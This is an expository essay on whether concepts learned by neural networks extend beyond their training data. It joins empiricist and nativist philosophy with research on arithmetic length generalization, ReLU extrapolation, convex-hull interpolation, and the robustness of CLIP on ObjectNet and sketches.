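# How far concepts learned from experience reach beyond the training data

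## The question and the terms it needs

Abstraction means forming a general concept or rule from particular experiences by keeping what they share and dropping the rest. Philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about where general concepts come from. Empiricists trace them to experience, while nativists hold that some concepts, or some knowledge of particular subjects, are present before learning and guide it. Deep learning, which trains many-layered artificial neural networks on large numbers of examples, is the largest test of the empiricist view so far, since engineers can know what a network contained before training and what it then learned from. The question is whether concepts learned this way hold in cases unlike the ones they came from or only in cases that fall between them, and whether new problems require knowledge that was present before learning.

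A child who has seen a few dogs will recognize a dog of an unfamiliar breed. Vukatana, Zepeda and colleagues (2020) reported an early form of this ability in *Eleven-Month-Olds Link Sound Properties With Animal Categories*. They showed infants one barking dog and one meowing cat, then put a new dog and a new cat side by side and played one of the two sounds. The infants looked more at the animal that matched the sound, even when its breed differed from the one they had just seen.

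A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, may well fail to add twenty-digit numbers if it was trained only on numbers of up to ten digits. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) lists an earlier method that let models trained on ten digits add twelve, and its own method raised that to eighteen. In *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026), an ordinary transformer made no errors on sums of up to eight digits. At nine digits it got only about 59% of the symbols in the answer right, even though the test supplied the correct earlier symbols at every step. At 32 digits, none of the models averaged above 17%.

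Prior experience complicates the contrast. Most of the infants had already encountered cats and dogs, in real life or in books and toys. When Vukatana and colleagues paired the dog with an unfamiliar sound, infants learned the pairing but did not extend it to new dogs. When the dog meowed, they did not learn the pairing at all. A transformer in an addition experiment usually starts from random settings and trains only on sums. The infants therefore brought something to the task that the network lacked, and the dispute is over what that was and whether learning can supply it.

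### What the examples leave open

The training distribution is the range of cases a system learned from, together with how often each kind occurred. Its support is the set of cases that could have occurred, however rarely. If a network trains on sums of one to ten digits, a ten-digit sum is inside the support and a twenty-digit sum is outside it.

The training data do not determine the answer to the twenty-digit sum. Ordinary addition fits every training example, but so does the rule "add correctly up to ten digits, and answer zero after that". *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) states formally that the rule defined by the training data is arbitrary for new cases outside the support. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that a system can generalize to a new environment only if that environment is related in some way to the ones it learned from.

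Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalization, such as ordinary addition, over others that fit the data equally well. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) shows that the way a network encodes position can affect this preference. All its networks learned from sums of up to five digits. Some received the position of each digit as a fixed place in the sequence, and the best of these scored 3.1% on six-digit sums and zero on anything longer. Others received the positions of digits relative to one another, and the best of these scored 98.3% at fifteen digits and 21.3% at twenty.

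A prior is an inductive bias described as knowledge or an expectation that the learner has before seeing the data at hand. It can be innate or learned. Smith and Slone (2017), in *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?*, describe a two-year-old who sees one green tractor, hears its name, and from then on calls red tractors and antique tractors by that name, but not backhoes or trucks. The child already expects things with the same name to share a shape. Children acquire this expectation by slowly learning their first 50 to 150 or so categories of named objects.

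### Moderate empiricism and nativism

The psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, put the dispute into a formula:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here *a* stands for innate algorithms, *r* for innate formats of representation, *k* for innate knowledge and *e* for experience. The formula applies to both animals and machines, and in a machine whatever the programmers put in before training counts as innate. On this account, a true blank slate would have no *k* or *r* and only a bare minimum of *a*, such as a rule for adjusting connections after reward, and everything else would come from experience. Marcus ascribes essentially this view to John Locke, the seventeenth-century philosopher who compared the mind to white paper. By the No Free Lunch theorem, no single learning algorithm is best for every problem, and Marcus infers from this that *a*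 can never really be zero.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2023), in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, objects that the formula caricatures empiricists. A mind with no structure would learn nothing from experience, and nearly all influential empiricists knew it. Locke compared the mind to blank paper because it starts without ideas, but he thought it came with faculties for storing and combining them. David Hume relied heavily on an inborn imagination. The formula better describes the behaviourist psychologists of the twentieth century, whom Buckner regards as outliers. His objection seems fair to Locke and Hume, but Marcus had a real target, because researchers at the AI company DeepMind had written that their Go-playing program learned "tabula rasa", from a blank slate.

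Buckner's position, moderate empiricism, rules out innate concepts. On this view, abstract knowledge of particular domains comes from experience processed by general-purpose faculties such as perception, memory, imagination and attention, which may themselves be innate. Hume held that simple ideas are copies of sense impressions. Buckner replaces copying with "systematic, domain-general transformations of sensory impressions", which can achieve far more than copying. A mechanism is more domain-general the wider the range of inputs it can handle. A memory store that can record anything is highly domain-general, while a prey detector that is triggered only by flies and only moves the tongue is about as domain-specific as a mechanism can be.

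Both sides accept that some structure is innate and that people learn most of their concepts. They disagree about how much of the innate structure is specific to particular domains. In *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate*, Margolis and Laurence (2024) describe this as a disagreement about the acquisition base, the unlearned psychological structures from which a mind acquires all its concepts. Empiricists think the base consists largely of sensory and motor representations and general learning mechanisms, while nativists think it also includes abstract representations and learning mechanisms for particular domains.

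Nativists disagree about how much is innate. The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke posits six systems of core knowledge, for objects, agents, social beings, number, places and forms. Margolis and Laurence expect the full inventory to be considerably richer. They argue, for example, that a learner with no inkling that things could be other than they are could neither form the concept of what might have been nor see the point of forming it. Empiricists reply, in an argument that Cain traces to Locke in *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*, that nativists who grant that people learn a great deal need two sources of concepts, while empiricists need only one, and that the simpler theory is better. Cain doubts that the comparison is so simple. The rest of the body consists of specialized organs, and many animals have specialized behaviour that they never learned, so a mind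 made only of general mechanisms would be an exception.

DeepMind's Go program shows how hard the line is to draw in practice. Marcus points out that its programmers built in the rules of the game, the layout of the board and tree search, a procedure for working through moves and countermoves. Buckner answers that tree search is compatible with empiricism as long as it applies equally well in many other domains, but concedes that tuning the network's layers to Go is more suspect. The rules of Go are even harder to defend on that ground, since they apply to only one game. Marcus and Buckner also disagree about convolution, a network design that lets a system recognize a pattern wherever it appears in an image. Marcus counts it as innate knowledge, while Buckner considers it a general bias, useful for any data with the right mathematical structure, spatial or not.

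Buckner proposes to settle the dispute by experiment. Engineers would program some agents by hand with innate abstract knowledge, give other, empiricist agents only general capacities for learning from the senses, and compare which are most successful or most like people on a range of important tasks. For the contest to be fair, the empiricist agents must start with more than Marcus's formula allows. The tasks must also vary widely, because Marcus notes that a small innate toolkit that suffices for games like Go and chess may be useless for other kinds of problems. A victory for the empiricist agents would prove only that a physical system can extract particular knowledge from particular data. It would not prove that human minds do it the same way, which Buckner thinks depends on whether the network and the brain share the right kind of structure.

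### Three kinds of novelty

Such a contest also needs some agreement on what makes a task new. Distribution shift is any difference between the cases a system learned from and the cases it later faces. P(x) is how often each input x occurs, and P(y | x) is how often the answer y goes with x. Either can change. A change in P(x) may only alter how often inputs occur within the training distribution's support, which is the set of inputs that can occur in training, or it may introduce inputs outside that set.

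In subpopulation shift, a model meets the same kinds of cases as in training, but in different proportions. Suppose a vision model learns from thousands of daytime photographs and a few taken at night, and is then used only at night. P(x) has changed, but every input is of a kind that occurred in training, and the training data do contain evidence about the right answers. The danger is that the model learned the rare cases badly. *Contextures* (2025) maintains that studying this kind of shift is enough for foundation models, the large models that developers train once and adapt to many uses.

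Other cases lie outside the support, such as a twenty-digit sum for a network trained on ten-digit sums. The rule of addition, and so P(y | x), has not changed, but the training data contain no inputs of this length, so the network's answer depends on its inductive bias. A vision model with no night photographs in its training set would be in the same position. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses a model that trained by day and works by night as its example of covariate shift, a term that covers any change in P(x), inside or outside the support. How unfamiliar an input is depends on how one describes it. Measured by length, a twenty-digit sum is unlike anything in training, but each of its columns holds two ordinary digits and perhaps a carry.

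The rule can also be new. Suppose the plus sign now means "add each column and throw away the carry", so that 27 + 15 makes 32 and 48 + 36 makes 74. The inputs are familiar, but a system that has mastered ordinary addition will get both wrong unless it works out the new rule from the examples. The nearest technical term is concept shift, a change in P(y | x), but that term also covers gradual changes in what a familiar label means, where nobody has set the system a puzzle.

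### Four positions

Four positions on the reach of learned concepts make different predictions about these cases, though a moderate empiricist can hold the last two together.

On the interpolation view, learned systems only estimate answers for cases that lie between their training examples, by some measure of "between". More data widens this range but never removes its limits. The view predicts that accuracy will fall as cases move away from the training examples, however large the system, and that apparent exceptions will turn out to have close neighbours in the data.

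On the core-knowledge view, learned systems can go further, but only with built-in knowledge of such things as objects, agents, number, space and cause. Marcus listed ten candidates for such knowledge, and LeCun replied in a public debate that none of them needed to be innate. If this view is right, systems with built-in knowledge will learn from fewer examples and handle unfamiliar cases better than systems without it, and extra data will not close the gap.

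The general-capacities view holds that domain-general faculties and enough varied experience suffice for learned concepts to reach beyond the training data. Buckner defends a moderate version, in which it matters a good deal which faculties the system has. In a more radical version, data and computing power are nearly all that is needed. If either version is right, systems with no hand-written knowledge of a domain will come to handle new cases in it as their experience grows more varied.

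According to the learned-priors view, a new problem requires the right expectations beforehand, but earlier learning can supply them, as it does for the child with the tractor. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) report a similar effect in a small language model. The longer the model had trained on ordinary text and code, the better it handled longer sums and larger mazes after further training on short sums and small mazes. If the view is right, the same network should reach further beyond its training data on a new task after related experience than after unrelated experience or none.

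## A curve outside its observed range

In *Of the Origin of our Ideas*, the opening section of the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argued that simple ideas copy sense impressions, so nobody can form a just idea of the taste of a pineapple without having tasted one. He then described an exception. A man who has seen every shade of blue but one is shown the others in order, from the deepest to the lightest. He notices a blank where the missing shade belongs, because the two shades on either side of it differ more than any other neighbours do. Hume thought most people would agree that the man could supply the missing shade from his imagination, and conceded that simple ideas do not always come from corresponding impressions. He kept his general principle anyway, calling the case "so particular and singular, that 'tis scarce worth our observing".

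The missing shade has a known neighbour on each side, so the man can reach it by imagining a shade halfway between them. Someone who has never tasted a pineapple has no such series to fill in. The example also doesn't show that imagination can go past the end of a series. To show that, the man would have to imagine the deepest blue after seeing only the lighter ones.

### Two curves through the same points

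Suppose a learner sees many points on the curve y = x², all with x between −1 and 1, and must then predict y at x = 3. A learner that fits a quadratic predicts 9. One that follows the curve to x = 1, where its height is 1 and its slope is 2, and then continues in a straight line at that slope predicts 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. Both curves fit every observed point.

Outside the observed range, many neural networks eventually continue a curve in a straight line. Their basic component is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive input through unchanged. Its graph is two straight lines that meet at a bend, and the graph of a network of these units is a chain of straight pieces. The chain has a finite number of bends, so it stays straight beyond the last one.

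More data improves the fit inside the observed range. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) fitted x² with small networks that could have at most twelve bends. As the number of training points rose from 5 to 150, the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052, while the number of bends the networks actually used rose only from ten to twelve. Most of the gain came from placing the bends better.

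As the fit inside the observed range improves, the answer at x = 3 approaches 5, although the correct value is 9. An idealized network that covers the range from −1 to 1 with ten straight pieces of equal width, joined at points on the curve, has a largest error of 0.01 inside that range and gives 4.6 at x = 3. With a hundred pieces, the largest error drops to 0.0001 and the answer rises to 4.96.

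A finite number of bends guarantees that the line eventually becomes straight, but not how soon. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that the predictions of an idealized two-layer ReLU network, infinitely wide and trained in infinitely small steps, approach a straight line along every direction from the origin, with a deviation in slope that shrinks in proportion to 1/distance. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, the predictions straightened almost as soon as they left the training range. The networks failed to extend quadratic, cosine and square-root functions, but they did extend linear functions, provided the training inputs lay in every direction from the origin. Errors were much larger when some directions were missing or when one input had stayed constant throughout training. The constant-input case is close to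 what the philosopher Toby Ord calls hyperpolation.

Networks built from other components extend the curve differently. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) proves that networks of tanh or sigmoid units, whose output levels off at both ends, flatten towards a constant. In the same idealized setting, even ReLU networks can extrapolate quadratically, as Kim (2025) found for points very near the origin in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*. When Xu and colleagues used units that square their input, a two-layer network extended a quadratic correctly, but a four-layer network did not, because repeated squaring produces higher powers.

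Xu and colleagues hypothesized that a network can extrapolate a curved function if the right non-linearity is already in its architecture or its input, so that the trained parts have only linear steps to learn. They proved this for a simplified case and tested it on several problems, including finding the shortest path through a network of roads. To find the distance to a junction, a standard algorithm takes the best distance found so far to each neighbouring junction, adds the length of the connecting road, and keeps the smallest total. If the architecture already takes the minimum, the network has to learn only the addition, and it handles unfamiliar maps well. If the architecture sums over the neighbours instead, the network has to learn to approximate the minimum, and its approximation fails outside the training range.

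Changing the input can have the same effect. In a problem about bodies moving under gravity, networks that received masses, positions and velocities did poorly on unfamiliar masses and distances. They did better when the researchers first combined those numbers into the expression for gravitational pull. Likewise, a network that receives u = x² instead of x only has to learn the line y = u, and continuing that line to u = 9 gives the right answer.

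Someone or something has to supply the right non-linearity. Rocha and colleagues argue that in every known repair, a person supplied it by programming in structure that matched the process behind the data. This would favour the core-knowledge view if the structure were always specific to one domain, as the gravitational expression is. But taking a minimum is useful in many domains, so by Buckner's standard an empiricist may build it in. Xu and colleagues also allow that earlier training on unlabelled data could supply a suitable representation, as the learned-priors view requires.

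### Why the data cannot choose

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a similar point about emeralds, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Nelson Goodman* explains. A thing is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before some future time t, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so these observations equally support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". Yet the two predict different colours for an emerald first examined after t.

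The mention of a time in the definition of "grue" is not enough to dismiss it, because whether a definition mentions a time depends on which words are basic. Goodman showed this by adding "bleen", which applies to blue things examined before t and to green things otherwise. If "grue" and "bleen" are the basic words, "green" has to be defined as grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise. Similarly, which continuation of the curve looks simpler depends on how the curve is represented. In ordinary algebra, a rule that is quadratic up to x = 1 and straight afterwards looks as contrived as "grue". But a ReLU network can continue in a straight line without any more bends, while continuing the parabola would require adding bends indefinitely.

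Goodman's own solution was entrenchment. People project "green" and not "grue" because they have used "green" in many more past generalizations. This describes how people choose between hypotheses that fit equally well, but it does not guarantee that the choice will be right.

The no-free-lunch theorem generalizes the difficulty. Marcus inferred from it that no learner can do without innate algorithms. Suppose two yes-or-no cases remain unseen. They can turn out in four ways, all consistent with the observed data. Whatever a learner predicts, it will be right about both cases in one of the four, about one case in two of them, and about neither in the last, so its average score is 50%. David Wolpert proved in 1996 that every learner, however much data it has, does no better than guessing on unseen examples when its score is averaged over all possible yes-or-no classification problems.

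Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) reply in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that the average gives every possible problem equal weight, while some problems might be more common in the world than others. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that produces them. Nearly all random data are incompressible, but real data sets compress well. The chance that a random string can be produced by a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string is at most about two in a million. A learner that prefers simple rules will therefore do better than chance in a world like this one, even though it would gain nothing on average across all conceivable worlds.

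Goldblum and colleagues also found that neural networks have such a preference, and that it extends beyond the kinds of data the networks were designed for. They turned tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images and gave them to computer vision networks. The tables had no spatial structure, yet the networks generalized well enough for the researchers to prove bounds on their error. GPT-3 favoured simple number sequences over complex ones, and so did untrained language models with random weights.

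This is a good answer to the claim that every domain needs its own specially designed learner, and it supports the general-capacities view. It helps less with the question about x = 3, because Goldblum and colleagues' argument is about problems on which a learner does badly, which they distinguish from test cases outside its training distribution. Simplicity also depends on the language the program is written in. The choice of language hardly matters for large data sets, but it can decide which of two short rules is simpler, such as "square x" and "square x up to 1, then go straight".

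Stronger assumptions allow stronger guarantees. *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that, for suitable classes of functions with very many variables, an approximation can remain stable outside the sampled region and improve at a known rate. The guarantee applies only if the true function belongs to such a class, and a learner cannot establish that from points inside the region alone.

If the data cannot supply the preference, other experience might. Clatterbuck (2023), in *Hume's Externalist Gambit*, finds a suggestion of this kind in Hume's reply to the objection that an idea of triangles built from past triangles could cover only those triangles. Hume answered that hearing "triangle" applied to many different figures makes what they share more noticeable, so the word also calls up new figures with the same feature. After learning many such words, people come to expect labels to stand for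 general kinds and will generalize even from a single labelled example, much as the two-year-old did after seeing one green tractor. On this reading, language brings part of the needed structure into the mind from outside. Clatterbuck presents this as a promising strategy for defenders of neural networks as models of the mind, but does not argue that it succeeds.

In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) gave language models a few points from an unknown function and asked for its value elsewhere, without step-by-step reasoning. With the same points, predictions improved when the prompt named the right family of functions, such as quadratic or logistic, and got worse when it named the wrong one. The word "quadratic" can affect the predictions only because earlier training on text connected it with a certain kind of curve, so the experiment fits the learned-priors view well. Even without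 any points, the models' answers could follow a default pattern such as a straight line, in some cases for inputs as large as 10,000.

### What counts as "between"

The interpolation view also needs a definition of "between". With one variable this is simple, since 0.3 lies between −1 and 1 but 3 does not. With many variables, the usual definition uses the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the known points. For nails in a board, it is the area inside an elastic band stretched around them. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, count a new case as interpolation if it falls inside the convex hull of the training set and as extrapolation otherwise. They argue that in data with more than about 100 dimensions, interpolation almost never happens.

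A short calculation shows why. Scatter 1,000 points uniformly at random in a cube with d dimensions, then add one more. To be inside the hull, the new point must at least lie within the observed range on every axis. On one axis, each of the 1,001 points is equally likely to be the lowest, and equally likely to be the highest. The new point is therefore at one end or the other with probability 2/1001, and inside the observed range with probability 999/1001. The axes are independent, so the chance of being inside on all of them is

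(999/1001)^d

This is about 0.998 for one dimension, 0.135 for 1,000, and 2 in a billion for 10,000, which is fewer than the number of values in a colour photograph of 60 by 60 pixels.

The chance of lying inside the hull is even smaller, because a point can be within range on every axis and still lie in a corner outside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about points scattered uniformly in a ball. As the dimension d grows, new points will almost surely fall inside the hull of the known points only if there are more than 2^(d/2)/d known points. At 100 dimensions, that is about 11 trillion.

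Pixels in real photographs are not independent, so Balestriero and colleagues also measured real images. They examined the 512 features that a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, computes for each image. With ten of these features chosen at random, 90% of ImageNet's test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With twenty features, 26% did, and with thirty, 1%. Networks classify such images very well, so the researchers conclude that extrapolation in this sense does not prevent good performance.

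The conclusion follows, but it does not show that networks can extend a parabola. The definition counts x = 3 as extrapolation, but it also counts an ordinary test photograph drawn from the same collection as the training photographs. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that complex data require extrapolation in this sense even when the training and test distributions are identical. Cen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use a similarly broad definition for language in *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models*, where extrapolation means handling sequences absent from the training data. They point out that a model in use almost never receives an exact prompt from its training, so nearly every conversation is extrapolation by this definition.

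Defenders of the interpolation view reply that it shouldn't be tested in pixel space. Photographs of faces, for instance, vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, and might lie on a manifold, a curved surface of few dimensions within the space of all possible images. In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) tested this on networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs. He took the 128 values in each network's last hidden layer and trained a second network to compress them to between two and sixteen numbers and then restore them. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to keep the original accuracy. In these smaller spaces, nearly all the test images lay inside the hull of the training images, and the more accurate networks needed fewer dimensions.

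Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. A curved line has only one dimension, but if it winds through many dimensions, a new point on it will usually fall outside the hull of the others. Methods that flatten data can also place a point between others when it was not between them originally. No corner of a cube, in any number of dimensions, lies inside the hull of the other corners, yet eight popular methods for drawing such corners in two dimensions placed some of them among the others. Bonnasse-Gahot's compression is better justified than a drawing because the classifier still works after it, which shows that the compressed numbers keep the information the classifier needs. However, this does not show that the hull in the compressed space is the right boundary between easy and hard cases.

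His own results suggest that it is not. In the sixteen-dimensional version, about half of the test images fell outside the hull, so he could compare two predictors of error. Being inside the hull did not reliably predict a correct answer. Distance from the nearest training image was a better predictor, with closer images more likely to get a correct answer. François Chollet, an AI researcher who also describes language models as interpolating, calls this pattern local generalization. Other work on images is consistent with it. *Over-parameterization* (2022) finds that test images lie outside the hull even in a 64-dimensional feature space, but calls the extent of the extrapolation "significant yet limited". *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) cites a result on handwritten digits in which the distance from an image to the hull of each digit's training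 examples was enough to identify more than 98.5% of test images.

Distance therefore makes the interpolation view testable, provided the researcher fixes the representation and the distance measure before seeing which new cases the network gets right. Otherwise any success can be counted as interpolation in some space, and any failure can be blamed on distance. The test also needs cases far from the training data. If a system stayed accurate on them, that would count against the view. Bonnasse-Gahot's test images came from the same collections as the training images, so they show how errors are distributed among ordinary cases but not what happens well beyond them.

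The parabola is a small counterexample. When the input is u = x², the training inputs run from 0 to 1 and the test input is 9, so the change of representation has moved the test case further from the data. A network that has learned the line y = u still gets it right, because it continues beyond the data in the same way as the rule. The shortest-path networks of Xu and colleagues also handled road lengths outside their training range. In both cases people chose the representation or the architecture with the answer in mind, so neither shows that a network can find a suitable one on its own.

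## Objects photographed in unfamiliar ways

Nobody can write down a formula for chairs as physicists can for gravity, so a network that recognizes objects has to learn its own representation of them. In the 2010s such networks usually learned from ImageNet, whose standard version has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Their scores on new ImageNet photographs improved substantially over the decade. But ImageNet photographs tend to show objects in their usual orientation, against typical backgrounds and from a few standard viewpoints. A network could therefore score well even if its concept of a chair covered only upright chairs in ordinary rooms.

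Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, built a test that removes the usual regularities in how objects are photographed. They had workers photograph assigned objects in their own homes, with the rotation, background and viewpoint varied at random, so a chair might lie on its side on a bed. The set has 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. On the shared kinds, the performance of six well-known networks from 2012 to 2018 dropped by 40–45% compared with ImageNet. The newer networks did better on both sets, but the gap remained large. Further training on ObjectNet's own pictures raised the scores only a little.

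In other respects the photographs were easier than ImageNet's, since most objects were centered and unobstructed. People generally have no trouble recognizing the objects, according to TechTalks' *Why computer vision algorithms need new benchmarks* (2019), although a few photographs confuse human viewers too. *A reanalysis and correction to ObjectNet* (2020) notes that ObjectNet has its own biases, because it consists of movable indoor objects that many people own. It therefore tests unfamiliar views of household objects and provides little evidence about unfamiliar views of trees or buildings.

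The networks also relied on different features from people. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) notes that people interpret drawings easily, while machines often depend mainly on texture. It cites a 2019 paper by Robert Geirhos and colleagues, which reported that ImageNet-trained networks are biased towards texture and that strengthening their preference for shape makes them more accurate and robust. A network with this bias might classify a cat-shaped figure with elephant skin as an elephant. Ordinary photographs do little to correct the bias, because the cats in them nearly always have both the shape and the fur of a cat. A rule based on fur therefore fits the training data about as well as a rule based on shape, much as "grue" fits the observed emeralds as well as "green" does.

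In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images and the text that accompanied them on the web. One of its two networks turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a piece of text. Contrastive training moves the two lists closer together when the image and text belong together and further apart when they do not. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with sentences such as "a photo of a chair" and "a photo of a teapot" and picks the closest. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled training set for the task.

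One version of CLIP scored 63.4% on ImageNet and 44.1% on ObjectNet. This drop of 19 percentage points, or 30% of its ImageNet score, is smaller on either measure than the drop in 2019. CLIP also scored 69.2% on ImageNet-R, a collection of art and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, and 42.3% on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white sketches. Although these scores are dated, CLIP is still useful for this question because researchers can retrain it on data they choose and see what changes.

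### Why CLIP did better

CLIP's varied training data could have helped in two ways. Seeing chairs in many settings might have taught it a more general concept of a chair that also applies in new settings. Or the web images it was trained on might already have included many pictures like those in the tests. Madan (2024) defends the first explanation in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Biological and Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that diverse data lead a network to form representations that stay the same when irrelevant features change, and that these representations also work on kinds of data absent from training.

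A fair comparison has to allow for the fact that a more accurate network usually does better on every test. Researchers therefore measure effective robustness. They plot the scores of many ImageNet-trained networks on ImageNet against their scores on a harder test, and fit a curve β that predicts the second score from the first. The effective robustness of a new network is then

effective robustness = (score on the harder test) − β(score on ImageNet)

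If networks that score 68% on ImageNet typically score 14% on sketches, a network that scores 68% on ImageNet and 45% on sketches has an effective robustness of 31 points, the difference between its sketch score and the typical one. Training on a random subset of the data lowers both scores but leaves effective robustness unchanged, so the number of images cannot explain CLIP's advantage.

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, examined five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, the kinds of images in it, text used in training, text used in testing, and the contrastive method. To isolate the effect of text, they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from Flickr. They trained one network on the photographs with these captions,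 using CLIP's method, and another on the same photographs with ordinary class labels. The network trained with captions was no more robust than the other.

In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues started with about 15 million captioned Flickr images. They first trained a network on the images alone, then taught it the ImageNet classes using labels found by searching the captions for class names. This procedure used no language model, yet the network was about as accurate as one trained with CLIP's method on the same collection. They concluded that CLIP's robustness came almost entirely from its more diverse images. Text helped indirectly, because it let OpenAI use hundreds of millions of images that nobody had sorted into classes.

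Full captions contributed no more to CLIP's robustness than bare class names did, which has some bearing on Clatterbuck's suggestion that language supplies structure a learner could not get from its other experience. The result does not refute the suggestion, because a class name is also a word that somebody applied to many different things. It also does not show which of the two explanations of why diversity helped is correct, because a more diverse collection can both teach better concepts and contain more pictures like those in the test.

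In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) removed the training images most like the test images to see how much CLIP's performance depended on them. They used LAION, a public collection of web images and captions similar to the one used to train CLIP, and measured how similar two images were by how close together a CLIP model placed them. LAION contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, while ImageNet's training set contained near-duplicates of only 0.04%. A LAION-trained CLIP recognized about 35% of the sketches with no close counterpart in its training data, but up to 69% of those with a duplicate. Bonnasse-Gahot found the same pattern in smaller networks.

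For each test sketch, the researchers found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION image that was even closer to the sketch. This removed 8.3 million of roughly 200 million images. Training a network on the rest lowered the score on sketches from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet-trained network with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would be expected to get about 14%. The same procedure for ObjectNet removed only 266,000 images and lowered the score from 44.0% to 43.7%. Close matches to individual test pictures therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's success.

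However, the deletions left many drawings in the training data. If the test included a sketch of a dog, similar dog sketches might be removed, but sketches of cats and horses would stay. In the 2024 study, Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimated that drawings, paintings and other renditions still made up at least 6.4% of the reduced collection, so they set out to remove the whole category.

Researchers sorted 19,000 LAION images by hand into natural images, renditions and ambiguous cases. They counted an image as natural if it preserved fine texture and as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified. They used most of these images to train classifiers, which picked out 57 million natural images from the collection. They set the classifiers strictly enough that about 98% of the images accepted in a check were correctly classified. They trained CLIP from scratch on the natural images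 and compared it with a CLIP trained on 57 million random LAION images. For the comparison, they used test sets from which they had removed images of the wrong kind.

On natural photographs, the network trained only on natural images scored 39.7%, slightly better than the 37.0% of the network trained on the random mixture. On renditions, it scored 17.8%, while the network trained on the mixture scored 39.6%. When the researchers replaced 13 million of the 57 million natural images with renditions, the score on renditions rose to 40.8% and the score on natural photographs barely fell. Adding more photographs did not make up for the lack of renditions, since the disadvantage was about the same at 4 million images as at 57 million. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that training on web-scale data creates an illusion of generalization to new domains.

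The word "illusion" is a little strong, because something learned from photographs did carry over to drawings, even if it was not enough by itself. A score of 17.8% is far above the 0.5% expected from guessing among the 200 classes of ImageNet-R, although a few drawings that the classifiers missed may have helped. Networks trained on more natural images also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given score on renditions.

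The 2023 deletion experiment and the 2024 experiment that trained CLIP only on natural images are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. CLIP did well on sketches when the closest matches were removed from its training data but other sketches remained, and badly when the data contained hardly any renditions. This is what one would expect if CLIP learned from drawings in general to rely on outlines rather than texture, and then applied this to objects it had rarely or never seen drawn. That would be abstraction in the ordinary sense, though limited to a style that the data already covered. The inference is tentative because the training collections differed in size and the deletions may have left some less similar dog sketches. The 2023 paper left open whether CLIP could combine sketches of cats with photographs of dogs to recognize a sketch of a dog.

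It is still unclear whether CLIP's gains on ObjectNet extend beyond what its training data covered. Networks trained only on natural images were as robust on ObjectNet's unusual photographs as those trained on the full mixture, so CLIP's gains there did not come from drawings. But the natural images presumably included many chairs on their sides and teapots seen from above, and none of these experiments removed all such pictures. Doing so would be hard, because unusual viewpoints are harder to separate from ordinary ones than sketches are from photographs.

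Prior exposure to drawings also complicates the comparison with humans. People recognize drawings easily, but nearly all have seen them since infancy, so their success does not prove that seeing only photographs or real cats would be enough to recognize a sketch of a cat.

### How often a concept appears

Even among concepts in the training data, how well a network learns each one depends heavily on how often it occurs. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, took 4,029 concepts from 27 tests of image recognition, image search and image generation. For each concept, they counted the training images that both showed it and mentioned it in the caption, across five collections of 3 million to 400 million images. They then compared these counts with the performance of 34 models.

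Performance rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

performance ≈ a + b × log(number of training images)

Each additional point therefore takes more images than the last. If going from 100 to 1,000 images of a concept adds ten points, the next ten points take another 9,000 images, and the ten after that another 90,000. The pattern held for different architectures and tasks. It also held when Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million training images most similar to the tests, and in models trained entirely on synthetic images and captions.

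More than two-thirds of the concepts that Udandarao and colleagues studied occurred at almost negligible rates relative to the size of the web collections. They therefore built a test of 290 of the rarest, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird, with about 130,000 images. Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet. The gap was narrower for the larger models, which suggests that the difficulty of learning a rare concept depends partly on model size.

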